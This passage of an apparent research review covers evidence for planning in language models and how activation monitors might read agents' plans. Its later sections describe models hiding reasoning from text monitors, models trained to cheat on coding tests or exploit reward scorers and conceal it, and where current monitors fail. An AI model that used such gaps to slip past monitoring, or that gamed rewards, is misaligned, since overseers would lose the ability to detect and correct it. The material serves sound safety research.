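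No intervention has shown that the model uses this map. The researchers moved the agent or the goal in 7-by-7 grids and patched activations between the original and changed versions. Patching one layer at a time never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, even at the formatting tokens, where the probes had found the map. Patching all layers at once changed the move only at the grid tokens or at the token just before the answer. Patching the grid tokens amounts to giving the model a different grid, and patching the token before the answer replaces everything the model computes the answer from. The grid is still in the prompt, so the model can look up what it needs while it reasons.

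### What would count as planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, illustrate why decoding a future token is weak evidence with a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, but nobody would say that it plans. They require a representation of a future word or concept that does two things:

- It causes the model to produce that word or concept later (forward planning).
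- It causes the model to produce earlier text that leads up to it (backward planning).

In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and deleting that representation may prevent it from writing "Austin" later. That would satisfy the first condition but not the second, because the model can predict "is" without knowing which city comes next.

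Hanna and Ameisen also tested an earlier claim that models plan. Given the first sentence of a story and a request for a new animal character, models write a sentence that mentions an animal, such as a fox. A probe on Llama-3-8B's activations at the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the activations at that token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The models switched to that animal less than 10% of the time. The probe may have relied on features of the story that make some animals more likely than others.

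### One word ahead

In their simplest positive case, the model has to plan only one word. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", it has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". In a similar task, it has to choose between "is" and "are" before a number, as in "Now there is 1 dog". The table shows how Qwen3 models did on the less common form of each pair.

| Parameters | "an" | "is" |
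|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | never | mostly wrong |
| 4 billion | sometimes | just below chance |
| 8 billion | more often | always right |
| 14 billion | over 80% | always right |

Smaller models didn't fail for lack of the answer. They could do the subtraction and still wrote "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, networks that replace a model's MLPs and express their output as a sum of a few interpretable features. Features for "accountant" were often already active before the model chose "a" or "an". Switching them off made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely in cases the model had got wrong. This also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so they have parts of the mechanism. Boosting random features didn't help.

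The "accountant" feature influences the choice of "an" mostly through intermediate features that promote the right article. When the researchers blocked the effects that pass through other features, the edits became much weaker. This counts against a simpler explanation, that the vector for "accountant" might happen to point towards "an" and so raise its score directly.

The mechanism isn't general. In a Spanish version with "el" and "la", the models had few such features, and editing them had little effect.

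### Rhymes at the end of a line

Rhyming couplets require a longer plan. In a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Hanna and Ameisen build on, the first line ended in "grab it" and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Editing the feature for "rabbit" changed both the final word and the words leading up to it, so this example meets both conditions.

The Qwen3 models fell short of this. At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme and boosted those for another. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word of the new second line and found that the rest of it made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original second line did. The circuit they traced uses the first line's ending only near the end of the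 second, so there is little need for a plan before then. Some larger models did prepare short phrases, such as "in the night".

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the point in the text where the model stores the rhyme. For instance, the first line might end in "fright" in one prompt and "fear" in another. They patched activations from the second prompt into the first and counted how often the model's next line rhymed with "fear". Probes could decode the coming rhyme at the line break, more clearly in larger models, so a plan might be there. The table shows how often the rhyme changed when they patched all layers at each position.

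| Model | Last word of the line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In every model except Gemma-3-27B, the information decodable at the line break had almost no effect on the rhyme. Those models attend back to the rhyming word instead, which is closer to recall than to planning. In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme depends on activations at the rhyming word until around layer 30, and on activations at the line break after that. Five attention heads carry most of the information from the word to the line break. Patching only what these heads copy from the rhyming word changed the rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for replacing the whole residual stream at the best layer.

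The patching rates come from only five pairs of prompts. Ma and Rui also measured only the rhyme, not whether the words before it were chosen to suit it. Gemma-3-27B therefore meets the first of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, but the results don't show whether it meets the second.

### Whole paragraphs

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) use a much looser standard, under which a model plans a paragraph if researchers can decode the paragraph's content before the model writes it. They tried two ways of reconstructing the next paragraph from Llama-3.2-3B's residual stream at the blank line before it. In the first, they pasted the activations into a copy of the model with an empty prompt and let it continue. In the second, they used a linear map to turn the activations into a vector that a separate text decoder could expand into a paragraph.

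| Text compared with the real paragraph | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Continuation from an empty prompt | 0.20 |
| Pasted activations | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the paragraph revealed | 0.50 |
| Linear map | 0.55 |
| Continuation with the full context | 0.82 |

The linear map and the pasted activations both recovered about as much as one can guess from the paragraph's first five tokens. The linear map identified at least the general subject 76% of the time, but it reproduced details with any supporting facts only 3% of the time, compared with 15% for the pasted activations. Attempts to decode an outline of the whole document recovered little beyond its subject. In Gemma-2-9B, the next paragraph's topic became readable only at the blank line before it, which suggests that the model prepares one paragraph at a time.

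Much of this could be information about the earlier text. The prompts told the model what to write about, so activations that only record the topic would also predict the next paragraph. A baseline that predicts it from the prompt and the earlier paragraphs would show how much the activations add. The pasted activations do influence the text in an otherwise empty context, but the model may not depend on them when its instructions are also in context. Pochinkov and colleagues leave open how much these signals affect what the model writes.

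### Which results meet the causal standard

Hanna and Ameisen wrote their conditions for language models, but we can apply them more widely by asking whether a model's representation of the future affects the outcome and the steps that lead to it.

| System and represented future | Affects the outcome? | Affects the steps before it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban agents: coming moves | yes | yes |
| Leela: the player's next move | not tested | yes |
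| Qwen3-14B: the next noun or number | yes | yes |
| Qwen3-14B: the rhyme | yes, in part | no clear effect |
| Gemma-3-27B: the rhyme | yes | not tested |
| GPT-OSS-20B: map and route | not shown | not shown |
| Llama-3.2-3B: the next paragraph | only with an empty prompt | not tested |

The Sokoban agents have the longest plans that meet both conditions, and they learned a single game in which almost every push depends on later ones. In the open language models, the evidence for both conditions is limited to plans for a word or a short phrase. The evidence for GPT-OSS-20B's route and Llama's paragraphs is still correlational.

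There is even less evidence about goals. In all these experiments, the goal came from the prompt or the rules of the game, so the researchers knew what to look for. If a model had a goal that nobody had assigned, they would have no obvious label for training a probe.

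## Whether such structure could be monitored

Monitors for AI agents typically read text. A second language model reviews the agent's actions and written reasoning, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Such a monitor has less to review when a model reasons without writing. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that, in AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra could solve problems without writing out its working, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For models that AISI had tested earlier, the limit was about 6 minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some of them faster than AISI expected.

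Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, cites the same trend as a reason Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more work into monitors that read activations. These are good reasons to want such monitors, but not evidence that they work. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), the limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood.

### Who does what to whom

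Consider two things a monitor might find in an agent's activations:

```
the model plans to deceive the user
the user plans to deceive the model
```

A monitor that only lists active concepts cannot distinguish "the model plans to deceive the user" from "the user plans to deceive the model", because both contain "model", "user", "plan" and "deceive". In the first case an operator should stop the model, while in the second the model may need protection. A useful monitor therefore has to detect which entity fills which role. It also has to distinguish the model's own plan from one in a novel it is summarising.

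### From concepts to facts

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) read out whole facts about a small artificial world from Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 that follows instructions. Each input text described two people, giving each person's country, job and favourite food.

The first step was to train a probe for each kind of concept (names, countries, jobs and foods). The country probe has one vector *u*<sub>i</sub> per country, which is the average activation for that country minus the average over all countries. At each token, the probe computes *u*<sub>i</sub> · *z*, where *z* is the activation, and outputs the country with the highest score, or nothing if no score passes a threshold. For "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand", these probes identify two names and two countries but not who lives where.

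To connect them, Feng and colleagues used the binding labels that Feng and Steinhardt had found earlier. They moved the labels of the two pairs to their midpoint, so that the model could only guess who lived where. Then they nudged the activation at "Alice" in a direction *x* and the one at "France" in a direction *y*, with opposite nudges for Bob and Thailand. Let *F*(*x*, *y*) be the average probability of the correct answers. It starts at 0.5 and rises if *x* and *y* match as labels. The matrix of second derivatives

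*H* = ∂²*F* / ∂*x* ∂*y*

shows which directions match, and its 50 strongest dimensions (out of 5,120) form the binding subspace. When the researchers exchanged the activations of two people within this subspace, the model exchanged their countries too.

In the last step, the method matches each country, job and food in the text to the name whose activation is most similar to its own within the binding subspace. This produces a list of facts such as LivesIn(Alice, France).

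The table compares these lists with the answers the model gave when asked about each fact. The overlap is the number of facts in both the decoded and the true list, divided by the number in either. One wrong fact out of six gives 5/7, or 0.71.

| Text | Asking: all six facts right | Asking: overlap | Probes: all six facts right | Probes: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 100% | 1.00 | 97% | 0.99 |
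| Short stories | 93% | 0.98 | 55% | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 40% | 0.78 | 26% | 0.78 |
| Simple sentences after "Always answer the opposite" | 7% | 0.49 | 98% | 0.99 |
| Spanish, after training to answer wrongly | 0% | 0.00 | 9% | 0.68 |

The researchers trained the probes only on the simple English sentences, so the results for stories and Spanish are encouraging. When they replaced the binding subspace with a random one, the overlap on simple sentences fell to 0.33, the score for assigning all six facts to one person. Many of the remaining errors come from missed concepts rather than wrong bindings. On the Spanish texts, for example, the food probe found exactly the right foods only 58% of the time.

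In the last two rows, the decoded facts were much closer to the truth than the model's answers. The third such case was gender bias. The texts stated the jobs and genders of two people, and the model was less accurate when the pairings went against stereotypes. The probe was less biased than the answers but still biased. The bias therefore seems to affect the model's record of the text as well as its answers, and a monitor that reads the record would share that part of the error.

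In all three cases the correct information was in the prompt, so a second model could have found it by processing the same text. The probe also makes it possible to compare the model's internal representation with its answer. A mismatch suggests that the model encoded the text correctly but answered wrongly for some other reason. An agent's plan is harder to monitor because it may not appear in the text.

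The method also has limits that matter for the two sentences about deception. With three people, the similarity measure didn't clearly separate the second from the third. The method infers the relation from the kind of concept (a country always means "lives in"), so it can't distinguish living in France from having left it. Because the similarity measure is symmetric, it could show that "model" and "user" belong together, but not which of them is deceiving the other. A monitor would need separate probes for roles such as "deceiver" and "deceived".

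### The verbalizable workspace

Propositional probes need labelled examples of every concept. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a method that needs none. For each layer, they measure how a small change in the residual stream *h* affects the final layer at the same and later positions, and average this over 1,000 texts:

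*J* = average of ∂*h*<sub>final</sub> / ∂*h*

The Jacobian lens multiplies an activation by *J*, then by the matrix that turns the last layer into word scores, to rank the whole vocabulary. The top words are those that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. The method gives every word a direction, and the "workspace" is the part of an activation that a few of these directions (usually at most 25) can reproduce. The term "workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory in which a small shared store makes information available to many brain processes.

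The workspace never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations, but it has a large effect on what a model reports. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping the workspace part of the concept for that of another item put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the rest of the concept was swapped at the same strength.

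Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to models that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on coding tests. Words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" ranked near the top at the start of its replies to ordinary coding requests but were almost absent in a comparison model. Another had learned to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to hide this. Its top words included "reward" and "bias" even for unrelated questions.

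These readouts would be useful in an audit, where auditors can compare a suspect model with a clean one on the same prompts. They are harder to interpret on their own, because the word "trick", for example, doesn't show who is tricking whom. In the coding model, the words also appeared after training on documents about cheating, before the model had practised cheating, so they may partly reflect what it had read.

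Gurnee and colleagues point out that a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the concepts are related. They also don't claim that monitoring the workspace is enough, because well-practised behaviour may bypass it and some plans have no one-word name. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved lens that finds intermediate reasoning steps more reliably, but its output is still a ranking of words.

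### Testing the workspace for roles

In November 2026, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested whether the workspace contains roles. They used 2,400 sentences in groups of four, like these:

```
                  doctor acts                              doctor is acted on
doctor first      The doctor treated the lawyer.           The doctor was treated by the lawyer.
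doctor second     The lawyer was treated by the doctor.    The lawyer treated the doctor.
```

The researchers trained linear probes to decode who acted from the activation at the end of the sentence. Each role occurs equally often in each position, so word order alone doesn't reveal who acted. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Part of the activation | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
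|---|---|---|---|
| Full residual stream | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Everything outside the workspace | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random subspace of the same rank | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| Workspace | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

The random subspace is the important control because any small part of an activation carries less information than the whole. Probes on the workspace did no better than probes on the random subspace, even when the probes were more flexible. A monitor that reads only the workspace would therefore probably miss a reversal of roles that a probe on the full residual stream could detect.

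However, the high scores in the first row hold only for pairs of people in the probe's training data. When Dawlah and colleagues trained the probe on two pairs and tested it on a third, accuracy on the full residual stream fell to 28%, below chance, which they attribute to the probing setup. With activations from the noun itself, accuracy was 59% to 64% on the full residual stream and 51% to 52% on the workspace. So even a monitor with full access couldn't rely on a probe that learned roles from doctors and nurses to detect whether a model is deceiving a user.

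They also tested whether the models need the workspace to assign roles, by deleting its ten most active directions at the noun. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, accuracy at naming who acted fell from 99% to 74%, while accuracy on a control question about the same people stayed at 92%. Deleting random directions caused almost no damage specific to roles. The result held for three versions of the lens at the noun, but not at the end of the sentence. Qwen3.6-27B showed no such damage.

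The result for Gemma-3-12B is less clear. Deleting the workspace at the noun lowered its accuracy from 88% to 74%, but its accuracy on the control question also fell, so the test can't isolate the effect on roles. Gemma-3-27B-IT was the only one of the three models with instruction tuning, and it is larger than the other Gemma model, so either difference could explain the exception. Its workspace may hold something the model needs to work out the roles, even though a probe can't read the roles there.

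A third experiment pushed activations along a direction for a role. This changed whom some of the models named, but it affected role assignment no more than pushing along the direction for a person who wasn't in the sentence. This is weak evidence, because the editing method failed a check in all three models. Exchanging "doctor" for "nurse" in the workspace hardly changed their answers, so the edits may have been too weak.

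A readout in full sentences could state roles directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions helped reveal cases where the model represented that it was being evaluated but did not say so. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that such methods can produce statements with no basis in the activations. Dawlah and colleagues suggest comparing this method with the workspace on their task.

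### Monitors for agents

Some actions are unsafe only in the context of the whole task. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) gives the example of an agent that pays an invoice when the user had authorised only a review. The vendor and the amount are right, and no message looks harmful by itself.

To isolate this kind of risk, Jiao and Anderson used pairs of transcripts with identical messages and actions. In the unsafe transcript of each pair, the description of the tool the agent called lacked some information. Three guard models, which are language models that label content as safe or unsafe, did no better than chance at ranking the pairs. Yet a single direction in the guards' activations ranked up to 94% of pairs correctly, and a direction in ordinary language models ranked up to 98% correctly. When the researchers edited the description of a tool the agent *didn't* call,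 the direction's accuracy stayed near chance. The direction therefore depends on the connection between the action and its tool, which is the kind of relational content a monitor needs.

They then built a monitor from such readouts and tested it on six sets of agent transcripts. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe transcripts.

| Monitor | Trained on all six sets | Tested on a set left out of training |
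|---|---|---|
| Best existing guard model (no further training) | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| Linear probe on Qwen3-4B | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| Readout from several layers of Qwen3-4B | 86.2 | 65.7 |

Most of the method's advantage disappears on unfamiliar data. Macro-F1 doesn't show how many safe transcripts a monitor would flag. The activations come from a model that reads the finished transcript, not from the agent while it acts, so the method improves the analysis of text but can't detect a plan that left no trace there.

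Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, read the agent's activations. They fine-tuned language models on examples of reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the intended task. The models then acted in a text game with added ways to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader. A monitor used the activations to give each step a reward-hacking score, from which it tried to predict the next action. Other versions also used the model's uncertainty about its next token (its entropy) and the context, including the previous action and whether the game currently offered a way to cheat.

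The table shows the results for Qwen when the monitor flags the riskiest 20% of steps. The false-alarm rates follow from the reported detection rates and the frequency of each kind of action.

| Next action | Monitor reads | Detected | False alarms among other steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any bad action (53% of steps) | Reward-hacking score | 20% | 20% |
| Any bad action | All signals and context | 31% | 8% |
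| Explicit cheating (2.5% of steps) | Reward-hacking score | 68% | 19% |
| Explicit cheating | All signals and context | 60% | 19% |

At this threshold, the activation score alone was useless for detecting bad actions in general, and adding the other signals helped. Adding them lowered the detection rate for explicit cheating, although adding only entropy raised average precision, a metric that gives more weight to the top of the ranking, from 0.134 to 0.156. Wilhelm and Kao conclude that monitors should take context into account, but the evidence for this is much better for bad actions in general than for cheating. Even the best detection rate for cheating comes with about 11 false alarms for every step caught.

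A high score also didn't mean that a model was about to cheat. The model trained only on cheating examples had the highest average score, but one trained on a mixture of ordinary and cheating examples cheated much more. The score seems to reflect a tendency that models act on only in some situations. Taking repeated readings may help, since *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* reports that following a probe across every token of a model's reasoning predicts the model's later behaviour better than a single reading.

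### Why monitoring is harder than probing

A monitor has to work on unlabelled prompts, and the directions it reads can move, as they did when Matsutani and colleagues added demonstrations to a prompt. A deployed monitor could therefore lose accuracy without warning. However, training can make a probe tolerate a good deal of variation, as the stories and Spanish translations suggest. The shifts that Dai and colleagues used to carry a readout between subjects are less helpful, because they require labelled texts, which an operator wouldn't have for a new task. The Jacobian lens avoids labels by averaging over many texts, but it seems to lose the roles.

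Some facts may also not be available to read until the model needs them. Tang and colleagues found no consistent record of the whole world at the last token, even in Llama-3.1-70B. What appears in the workspace also depends on the question. When Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to continue a story set in the past, it used the right tense, but the word "past" never appeared in the workspace. The word appeared when they asked when the story took place. So a model can use information that a workspace monitor doesn't show.

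Arguably, an agent has to retrieve a fact before acting on it, so a monitor could read the activations just before each tool call and search earlier positions as propositional probes do. It could also prompt a copy of the agent with a question and read what the copy retrieves. This is riskier because the question might make the copy work out something that played no part in the original agent's decision.

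The hardest problem is the lack of ground truth. Researchers can check a probe against the true board in an Othello game, but they have no such record of why an agent sent an email. They can instead create cases with known answers by training a model to pursue a hidden goal or by changing one fact in a transcript. These cases let them measure errors, though a goal they implanted may be easier to detect than one that arose by accident. Editing the activations can also partly make up for the missing ground truth.

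### What a convincing demonstration would measure

A good test would start with pairs of sentences like the two about deception, which use the same words but reverse the roles, so that a monitor that detects only concepts would score 50%. The people, verbs and tasks should all be new to the monitor. In some cases the deceptive plan should appear nowhere in the text, and in others it should belong to a fictional character. The test should also include long transcripts and prompts with many examples, because the directions may move in these.

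The main result should be the monitor's detection rate at a fixed, very low false-alarm rate. Suppose an agent takes a million steps, of which 100 are part of a deceptive plan. A monitor that detects 90% of those steps and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise about 10,000 false alarms and 90 correct ones. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, it would raise about 100 false alarms.

The demonstration should also compare the activation monitor with a strong language model that reads the same transcript. The cases where the language model fails matter most, because detecting what is already in the text doesn't require access to activations.

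Finally, the researchers should swap the two roles in the agent's activations. The monitor's reading and the agent's next action should both change to match, and random edits of the same size should produce neither change. Feng and colleagues ran a similar test for countries in short texts. For agents, Wilhelm and Kao reduced cheating in some models by subtracting the reward-hacking direction, but that direction represents a single tendency rather than who is doing what to whom.
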